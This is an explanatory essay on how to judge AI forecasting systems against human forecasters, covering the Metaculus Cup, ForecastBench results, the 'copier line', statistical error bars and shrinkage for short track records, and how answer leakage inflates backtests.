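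A newer model didn't guarantee better forecasts either. Among Metaculus's simple bots, the one with GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points and the one with o3, a much older OpenAI model, averaged 8.5. If your 60% comes from a general chatbot with a search tool, it may not be as accurate as a forecast from the bots that nearly matched the Pros. In November, though, Alexander estimated that general models were only about six months behind the specialised ones, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

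### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament that anyone can enter and that ranks people and bots together. It has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

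The most likely winner is a bot called laertes. On 20 August, while the Cup was still running, it had 660.6 points, the best human, benshindel, had 620.6, and bots held five of the top ten places. The leaderboard appears in *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen. A 40-point lead over about fifty questions is less than one point per question, so a single surprising outcome could have changed the order.

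De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, and there are good reasons not to treat the Cup as a strict test of accuracy. The crowd's forecast is usually visible, so a bot can start from a number that is already very good. A bot can also answer every question and revise its forecasts whenever news breaks, which few people have time to do.

One of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. It outranked most of them mainly because most answered few questions. Among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd.

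AI forecasters have the advantage of not getting tired. De Neufville describes how Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He thinks AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He also says the bots can't read some web pages, can be overconfident in their own reasoning, and can miss connections that other forecasters would notice.

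The autumn Cup won't settle whether the summer result was a fluke until after it ends, which Metaculus has scheduled for 1 January 2027.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests far more systems on far more questions. Each round has 500 questions, half of each kind:

- Dataset questions come from templates filled in with published statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of violent incidents. A typical one asks whether a figure will be higher on a certain date than it is now.
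- Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Most concern particular events, so the OpenAI question would belong here.

The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about events with no close precedent. An AI can gain a lot on dataset questions by looking up many figures and calculating base rates.

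New AI systems and superforecasters have never answered the same questions on ForecastBench, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024 and those questions can't be used to test a system built in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how to compare them by adjusting each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's own Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on market questions where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017 (lower is better). Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the entrants did on them.

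AI systems caught up with superforecasters slightly sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. Its post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that AI systems would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. In July the Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi AI's system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

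The Institute tested whether each system could be exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got these p-values:

| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy. Cassi AI's result is the strongest of the four, because a gap like the one measured would be common between equally good forecasters. The other systems could well be a little worse than superforecasters, since a p-value of 0.15 is only weak evidence either way. The Institute concluded that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

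A second, provisional list, which ranks systems only on dataset questions, had 17 entries above the superforecasters. A simple scaffold was sometimes enough for good results. One entry from xAI gave its model the question and ordinary search tools, asked for eight forecasts and averaged them.

### Whether the human baseline is fair

A week later Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected that the Institute was comparing AIs that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The objection has some merit, because the superforecasters in the comparison worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

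People were probably not much worse at forecasting in 2024, when the superforecasters made their forecasts, than they are now, except that today they can use AI to help. The larger risk is that the superforecasters' questions were unusually easy or hard in a way the adjustment doesn't capture. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, checked for this on market questions. It found that the adjustment gives overly good scores to forecasters whose questions are hard for the market, but correcting for this would improve the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

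A more serious weakness is that there are few human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered 90 market questions once, and only 57 of those questions have resolved. These 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score. However many questions the AIs answer, the comparison on market questions can't be more precise than the human data allow. The superforecasters' score of −0.017 has a 95% interval from −0.035 to −0.002, and Cassi AI's adjusted score of −0.022 is well inside it. With so little human data, an AI can easily be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

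The Institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would give current AIs and humans the same questions. Good Judgment, however, expects this comparison to become outdated too unless the humans can work in teams and keep updating their forecasts.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgment. It points out that sports and climate databases settle two of the Institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is a fair complaint about those examples, but a question can require judgment beforehand even if a database later contains the answer. For example, the OpenAI question has a clear answer in a public register of filings, but nobody could have looked it up in advance.

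Good Judgment cites as better evidence a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence because the test was a backtest and the Federal Reserve meets only eight times a year. Correctly forecasting a cut at 100% instead of 92% also improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

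In the same reply, Good Judgment noted that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every competition. That described the results up to mid-2025. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), which Metaculus published in September, shows that the margin had almost vanished in the spring 2026 results.

The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench's published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts were the same ones from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which changed how ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into index points. Index scores for different forecasters are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

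### The copier line

ForecastBench shows entrants in its main tournament a market price for each market question. Suppose the price implies a 55% chance of OpenAI filing in time. An AI that knew nothing about OpenAI could answer 55% and do about as well as the market. A good score on market questions may therefore reflect the traders' knowledge more than the AI's.

Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by always submitting the price it was shown, and called this the copier line. In August 2026 the line was 70.9 on ForecastBench's index. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below the line.

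Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 forecasters, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each forecaster, Dominus averaged the gap between its Brier scores and the market's, then redrew its questions at random 2,000 times to estimate how much of the gap could be due to luck. Of the 527, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters looked clearly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

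With 527 forecasters, though, a few will look good by chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than the market, while all 442 that had been significantly worse still were. Dominus argues that Cassi AI and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi AI, because the Institute had singled it out for doing well on largely the same questions.

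Entrants saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but ForecastBench measures difficulty by the price on the due date, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). An entrant that copied the price it saw would therefore look slightly worse than the market, and over enough questions it could be one of the 442 that Dominus describes as worse than the price they were given. The count of 204 out of 273 is a fairer measure of how many entrants failed to improve on the price they saw, although some of those 204 may have been unlucky.

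The same detail makes the superforecasters' result more impressive, because they beat a price newer than the one they had. It may also make Cassi AI's result more impressive, unless the system looked up the latest price itself.

In an experiment, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 on the index when given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. These models lack the search tools and scaffolds of the leading entries, so your AI may do much better without a price than they did.

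The 442 entries are also a poor guide to the best current systems, because the full set of 527 includes entries going back to 2024. The copier line can't show whether a good AI has information that the market lacks, which is a better question for you.

An AI that scores worse than the market can still add useful information. The system built by Alur and colleagues scored worse than market prices it hadn't seen, but forecasts that combined its estimates with those prices were more accurate than the prices alone. An AI can also match the market by copying prices rather than doing useful research. A forecast very close to the price doesn't prove copying, though, as Dominus acknowledges, because careful research may lead to the same number. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where most competent forecasters would agree anyway.

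An AI forecaster adds information to a market price only if its departures from that price help predict outcomes. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, tested this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that leading language models added almost nothing to the price in a busy market, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though they took part in only one round.

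That is hard to reconcile with the gain Alur and colleagues found. Their system did not see the market price, which may have kept its errors more independent of the market's, or leaked answers may have inflated the gain. The Vaticinus analysis dates from June, before the Institute announced Cassi AI's result, and concerns language models in general more than the best specialised systems.

Trading profits would be good evidence that an AI forecasts better than the market. At a conference in June, Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, though he concedes that the stock-market result could be luck. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so you can't infer from a few successes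 how a typical AI would do.

### A starting estimate for your AI

These tests have different weaknesses. The Pro series has current human forecasts that the bots can't see, but only about a hundred shared questions a season. ForecastBench has thousands of questions, but its human forecasts are few and old. The Cup ranks people and bots on the same questions, but rewards persistence as well as accuracy. Yet by summer 2026, the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on average in all of them. Such different flaws are unlikely to have all produced the same result by accident. However, none of the tests establishes that AIs are better than the best humans. Most of the questions also resolved within months.

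A leading AI system is probably more accurate than you on questions like these, unless you forecast about as well as a Metaculus Pro. If your AI is one of the leading systems, you can start by assuming this even before you have seen many of its forecasts graded.

An AI that has never been near the top of a leaderboard is likely to be less accurate. Suppose you put OpenAI's chance of filing at 30%, a busy market puts it at 40%, and your AI puts it at 60%. If all you know about the AI is that it is a typical ForecastBench entrant, the market's forecast would be a better replacement for yours than the AI's.

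## Judging skill from a short record

The live tests give you a starting estimate of how accurate your AI is. You then need to decide how far its few graded forecasts should change that estimate. If the AI has beaten you over 20 questions, its lead probably reflects both skill and luck.

### The error bar on a lead

One forecaster's measured lead over another is the average difference between their scores on the questions both answered. The typical error due to luck in this average is its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured lead.

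You can calculate s, the spread per question, from a published interval. For the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring 2026, Metaculus gave an interval of 3.6 points either side of the average. That is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a spread of about 18 points per question.

The spread tells you how many questions it takes to detect a true gap:

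n = (2.8 × s / gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives you an 80% chance of noticing a gap that is real. If the bots were truly 10 points behind the Pros, 26 questions would usually show it. A true gap of 1.25 points, the one measured that spring, would take about 1,650, or nearly seventeen seasons of the test at its present size. (Both figures assume that you check once, after a number of questions you fixed in advance.)

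Judging a single bot takes more questions than judging a team, because a team's median is steadier than one member's forecasts. In the individual rankings that spring, GreeneiBot2's score varied by about 30 points from question to question and Preseen-Atlas's by about 45. At those spreads, detecting a 10-point gap takes between 70 and 160 questions.

### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

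Suppose you give an event 20% and the AI gives it 10%. If it happens, you score 0.64 and the AI scores 0.81. If it doesn't, you score 0.04 and the AI scores 0.01. The outcome changes your score by 0.6 and the AI's by 0.8, but the difference between them by only 0.2. If you and the AI had answered different questions like this one, these swings wouldn't cancel, and you would need about 25 times as many questions to measure the average difference between your scores equally well.

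Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the general rule. If two forecasts are d apart and the event's true chance is q, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of

2d × √(q(1 − q))

If you forecast 30%, the AI forecasts 60%, and the true probability is 60%, the AI's Brier score will be better than yours by 0.09 on average. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.29, about three times as large as that average lead. If every question were like this, you would need 84 of them for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the AI was better. If your forecasts were only ten points too low, you would need about 750.

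By the same arithmetic, it takes a long time to show that an AI beats a market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who typically differs from the price by 15 points needs about 350 resolved questions to show a lead of 0.02, and about 1,400 to show a lead of 0.01. They also simulated three agents that forecast from the true probabilities with some noise added. After 350 forecasts each, the agents led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, too little to distinguish from luck.

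All these figures assume the questions are unrelated. Five questions about OpenAI's listing may all depend on one decision by its board, and a forecaster who guesses that decision correctly will do well on all five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about US policy in 2025, many of which depended on who won the 2024 election.

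If your questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of c, then n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) unrelated ones. Twenty questions in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as seven unrelated questions. You rarely know the correlation, but you don't need to guess it if you compute the error bar by resampling whole groups at random instead of single questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) does this with groups of questions from the same source and month.

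### How much of a measured lead to believe

You have to settle on a number for OpenAI's filing whether or not the AI's lead is statistically significant, so you need the best estimate of its true lead.

You start with two estimates. One is the measured lead, which luck throws off by about s/√n. The other is the lead you expected before you saw any of the AI's results, called the prior mean. It is off by about t, the amount by which true leads vary among systems of this kind. The formula for mixing two forecasts with unrelated errors works equally well on two estimates of a lead, and it gives

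expected true lead = measured lead × t²/(t² + s²/n) + prior mean × (s²/n)/(t² + s²/n)

This is shrinkage. With few questions, s²/n is large and the estimate stays close to the prior mean. As the record grows, s²/n falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the measured lead.

Suppose you and the AI typically differ by 24 points, as in the earlier example, so that the difference in your Brier scores varies by about 0.17 per question, and that true leads among similar systems vary by about 0.03. After n graded questions, the share of the measured lead you should keep is then n/(n + 32), so your prior carries as much weight as 32 graded questions.

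Suppose two bots have each beaten you by 0.06, one over 20 questions and the other over 300. If you expected no lead beforehand, you should estimate the first bot's true lead at 38% of the observed lead, or 0.023, and the second's at 90%, or 0.054. In the earlier formula, your forecast's weight is 1/2 − lead/(2D), where D, the average squared gap between your forecasts and the bot's, is 0.0585. Your forecast therefore gets a weight of 30% against the first bot and 4% against the second.

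| The AI's record | Your forecast if you expected no lead | Your forecast if you expected a lead of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% |
| Ahead by 0.06 over 20 questions | 51% | 56% |
| Ahead by 0.06 over 300 questions | 59% | 60% |

Your forecast depends heavily on what you expected beforehand when a bot's record covers 20 questions, but hardly at all when it covers 300. If you took the measured lead at face value, you would copy both bots.

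If your prior is strong, you may also still expect the AI to be more accurate than you after a bad start. Suppose you expected it to lead by 0.03, but it has done worse than you by 0.02 over 20 questions. Your best estimate is then that it is more accurate by about 0.01, so you would give its forecast 59% of the weight and forecast 48% yourself.

### Where the prior comes from

The prior mean and spread both depend on which systems you compare yours with. If an unknown hobbyist built the bot, the natural comparison is with the whole field, where true skill varies a lot, so you can learn a good deal from a short record. If the bot comes from a company with other bots near the top of a leaderboard, you would expect a larger lead and a narrower spread, so its results on the first 20 questions should change your estimate less.

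You can estimate the spread in skill from a leaderboard by taking the variance of the scores and subtracting the part that luck explains. The ten highest-ranked bots in Metaculus's spring tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question. Those averages had a standard deviation of 2.1, and a typical standard error was 2.3. Luck alone could therefore account for all the differences among them, and you would have little reason to prefer the first bot to the tenth. This calculation is rough because choosing only the leaders narrows the spread, and bots that answer the same questions share some of their luck.

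The builder is a useful clue to a bot's skill. The two bots Preseen entered that spring averaged 18.25 and 18.26 points. The underlying language model is another clue. When Metaculus ranked 65 of its simple bots against one another, the twelve best averaged between 5.9 and 11.3 points. If you know only which model your AI uses, a score like that is a reasonable starting point, although a good scaffold may improve on it.

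### Whether a new version inherits the old record

If the builder has switched to a newer language model since earning the record you were shown, there is a good case for counting that record toward the new version. The search tools, prompts and maintainers may be the same, and if you discard the record after every update, you may never have a usable one.

An update can make a system worse, and nobody will know until enough questions resolve. For example, the simple bot with GPT-5.2 averaged 2.7 points less than the one with the older GPT-5.1, although their confidence intervals overlap (5.1 to 12.1 and 7.2 to 15.5, respectively).

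After an update, you can discount a system's old record instead of keeping or discarding all of it. If an update typically shifts a system's true lead by 0.02, up or down, you can add the square of that, 0.0004, to the luck term s²/n for the old questions. In the running example, 300 questions answered by the old version then count for as much as 58 answered by the new one. An old record of any length would count for at most 72.

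An earlier version's score is also safer to carry over to a new version than its rank, because a system can improve and still drop in the rankings if its competitors improve faster.

### Picking the best of many

You may have chosen your AI because it came top of a table. The winner of any ranking has usually been lucky as well as good, so its measured lead overstates its skill. Suppose there are 50 bots that are, on average, exactly as accurate as you, with true leads that vary by 0.03. You pick the one with the best score:

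| Questions each bot has answered | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| 300 | 0.071 | 0.064 |

These are averages, calculated assuming each bot's luck is independent. After 20 questions, luck accounts for more than 60% of the winner's lead. The winner is also probably not the best bot, since the most accurate of the 50 would have a true lead of about 0.067.

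Each true lead in the table is the measured lead multiplied by n/(n + 32), and this shrinkage already corrects for having picked the winner. The correction works only if the prior describes all 50 bots. If a vendor privately tested 50 versions and showed you only the best one, a prior based on finished products would be too generous, so it helps to ask how many versions the vendor tried.

Metaculus's ranking by total points also guards against lucky winners. In spring 2026, a FutureSearch bot that had answered 51 of the 297 questions finished 41st, and winstonBot, with 137, finished 21st, though both had average scores per question good enough for the top five. Ranking by totals is a harsh form of shrinkage, because it treats every unanswered question as an average performance. It keeps only 17% of the FutureSearch bot's average, whereas multiplying by n/(n + 32) would keep 61%. That is reasonable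 for a tournament that wants bots to answer everything, but a low total is not a good reason to dismiss a system.

Overconfidence can also help a forecaster come first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin flip, but answers every related question as if one side were sure to win. This forecaster has an even chance of scoring very well or very badly, and so is more likely to come first than an honest forecaster. If many systems compete, the top one may therefore have taken a large gamble that succeeded. Testing the same system over several separate periods would expose this, because the gamble is unlikely to succeed every time.

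Even without such tactics, the better forecaster often loses a short contest. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites an estimate that a forecaster who adds substantial noise to perfect forecasts would beat the perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

### Claims of profit

Vendors often advertise trading profits instead of accuracy scores. Profits need the same corrections, and they have the added drawback that a few large bets can dominate them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a live trial in which an AI agent traded in 129 markets. The agent returned 80%, but only 24% without its three best and three worst trades.

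Profit also depends on how much a trader bets and when. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that all six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The models can't have been much better at forecasting on one site than on the other, so most of the difference probably came from how they traded.

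The best evidence on choosing trading methods by past profit comes from cryptocurrency. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 AI trading methods on market data from 2025, then ran the best of each type with simulated money on a live exchange from June to September 2026. The eight machine-learning methods selected for the live test had made between 25% and 72% in the 2025 test, but six of them lost money in the live one.

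| Method | 2025 backtest | Summer 2026, live prices |
|---|---|---|
| GATs (best in the backtest) | +72% | −9% |
| TCN (second best) | +63% | −33% |
| Qwen (worst in the backtest) | −69% | +38% |
| Buying and holding Bitcoin | −8% | +30% |

GATs and TCN also lost money when Yu and colleagues simulated the same summer from historical prices, so the practical difficulties of trading didn't cause the losses. The methods had either suited the 2025 market or been lucky that year. One summer in one volatile market is also a small sample, so Qwen's recovery is no reason to trust it either.

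Someone with no skill who bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in F chance of ever multiplying their money by F. The founder who told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million had multiplied it by about 57,000, so luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similar. A gain of 25%, like the other founder's, is much weaker evidence of skill, because an unskilled gambler who stops when ahead can achieve it up to 80% of the time, even without a rising stock market to help. The first founder's system must be good at something, but that could be spotting stale prices quickly, which wouldn't help you with OpenAI's filing.

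### Why backtests overstate skill

A vendor with few live results may offer you a backtest on a thousand old questions. Luck is a minor problem with so many questions, but the AI may have had some way of knowing the answers.

The AI may have read the answers to past questions in training. Builders sometimes tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date, but this works badly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models that instruction and compared their scores on questions from before and after their training. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention later events. You therefore can't rule out leaked answers by reading the AI's explanation.

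Asking the model what it knows doesn't help much either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as a guess. A backtest would count that answer as an excellent forecast, even if the model had memorized the price.

Even a slight memory of the outcome can distort an AI's score. Suppose an AI would have said 30% without knowing the outcome, the event happened, and a vague memory of it moved the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%. Its Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.12. Zhang and Stadie point out that half the leaked information always brings three-quarters of the benefit, because the score squares the error. The benefit is largest on questions whose outcomes surprised people, and those are the questions on which the AI will seem to have forecast better than you.

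In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of the forecasting questions. A single document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

Leakage can also change which system looks best. On Douven's original set of questions, an average of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than an average of ten large commercial ones. On questions that resolved after all the models' training, it was only 9% higher. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth out of fifteen, though the second set had only 94 questions, so some of the change in ranking was probably luck.

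However, a model can appear to have seen leaked answers when it only has more recent background knowledge. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stopped before it, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On later questions the two were about equally good. Li and colleagues attribute the gap on the late-2024 questions to leaked answers, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would also have had more recent background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie showed how much that can matter by testing five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training, so that none could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061.

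When Zhang and Stadie corrected for this, they found a clear sign of leakage in only one leading model, GPT-5.5, whose advantage jumped by 0.078 at its training cutoff. Their tests of the other models could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so leakage may have helped those models too.

Search is often a worse source of leaks than memory. Builders usually restrict a backtest's searches to pages dated before the forecast, but websites update old pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 old forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One search for news of North Korean missile tests, limited to 2021, returned a 2016 article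 with a sidebar headline about a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model either clean pages or leaky ones. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the leaky pages and 0.242 with the clean ones, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. This gap is close to a worst case, because they used only questions for which some page revealed the answer.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, found that four models scored 13 to 16 points higher, out of 100, when the pages were filtered only by date than when they were filtered by both date and content. The best and worst of the 27 systems in their main test were only 11 points apart, so a lax filter could lift a poor system above a good one. Not all of the 13 to 16 points came from leaks, since the stricter filter also removed some legitimate pages.

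Date-filtered news doesn't always leak later information. Lu collected news for 130 questions on the day each one opened, and for 334 questions afterwards with a date filter. Models' scores on the two sets were not significantly different. The models saw only short summaries of news articles, which leave out sidebars and may be harder to contaminate.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if the AI's memory and search results don't. Suppose a backtest run today includes the question "Will OpenAI file to list its shares before 2035?" Nobody could have graded it yet unless the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another could be answered easily by anyone who knew when they had resolved.

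Questions written from news reports after the event have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged more than 90% of the set too specific to have been asked in advance, and even crude classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

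A backtest is more believable if every question resolved after the language model's release. The release date is a safer limit than the official training cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues warn can be a few months too early. The builder should also have used web pages saved at the time, and questions that people wrote before the outcome was known.

If you can't confirm any of this, you can still use the backtest if you discount it. Suppose the AI beat forecasters like you by 0.10 over 1,000 backtest questions, and you think leaks and hindsight account for about 0.05 of that lead, give or take 0.05. You can then subtract 0.05 from the lead and add the square of your uncertainty, 0.0025, to the luck term, as you would for an old version's record. After that adjustment, the 1,000 questions count for about as much as eleven live ones. If you had expected no lead, the backtest would raise your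 forecast for OpenAI's filing from 45% to 48%.

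## Whether the record covers your question

If a system has forecast more accurately than you on 300 live questions, it is probably better than you at similar questions, but your own question may be quite different.

Testers mostly ask about events a few weeks or months away, and they choose events whose outcomes nobody will dispute. Astral Codex Ten's examples from the Metaculus Cup are who will win Nepal's elections and whether the US will attack Iran. ForecastBench includes some longer-range questions, but most of those are still open. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out early in 2026 that the resolved questions leaned towards short-range topics with plenty of data.

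People often want to know about things much further off, such as how mass immigration will change a society over several decades, or about what a policy would do if a government adopted it. Waiting won't fix the mismatch, because nobody can grade an AI's answer about 2040 until 2040, and by then nobody will want advice from that system.

The question about OpenAI filing before 15 March is well within the tested range because it came from a tournament, but "Will OpenAI be one of the world's ten most valuable companies in 2040?" is not. The system would answer both with a percentage, reasons and sources, so you would have to notice the difference yourself.

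### The treaty case

In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that was putting much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment but didn't give up hope. He concedes that his refusal is "a bad look", because in the same essay he worries that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

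His reason is that these systems have proved accurate on questions such as who will win the next election. He doubts that their skill carries over to long-term, society-wide or truly weird events. He still expects them to beat the average person on those, but not necessarily the smart people you trust. He adds that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

Alexander could be accused of deciding where the AI's competence ended only after seeing a number he disliked, and the essay offers some support for this. His question about halving respiratory infections by 2040 is about as far from the tested questions as the treaty question is. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, in line with FutureSearch's 7%. Alexander said that only waiting until 2040 would settle the question, but he was pleased that the forecasts agreed and didn't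 object that the question was outside the systems' range.

One way to tell whether his reason is an excuse is to ask whether he would have applied it to a forecast he liked. If the systems had given the treaty 40%, the same reason would have required him to discount that too. It is hard to answer this honestly afterwards, so it helps to write down which subjects you trust an AI on before you see its answers.

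A 1% forecast can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so doubts about the AI justify a somewhat higher forecast, but not keeping the one you had before. Suppose you had put the treaty at 10%. The log-odds average of the two AI forecasts is about 1.5%. Averaging that with your 10%, also in log-odds, gives 4% if the AI forecasts get half the weight, and still only 6% if they get a quarter.

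Better evidence would come from closely related questions that resolve soon, such as whether the two governments will hold another round of talks this quarter. If AI forecasters did as well on those as on elections, Alexander's reason would be much weaker.

He may also have had less need to reject the number than he thought. The question requires a treaty, a slowdown and one particular method of enforcement, so a looser agreement could be much more likely even if the low forecast is right. A campaign with a 1% or 2% chance of success can also be worth funding if success matters enough.

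### Superforecasters on AI progress

The claim that experts have beaten superforecasters on AI has good support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and these are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

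| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all of them. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they provide less evidence than two unrelated questions would.

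The experts had no such advantage on clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so you could not have told from the superforecasters' overall record that they were weak on AI.

Forecasters went on underestimating AI after that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results, including his own forecasts for a panel that the Institute surveys regularly. On the two tests in this table he had been more optimistic than most of the panel:

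| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or jobs by now.

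AI forecasters seem to share this weakness with human superforecasters. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this miss would mean little without the others.

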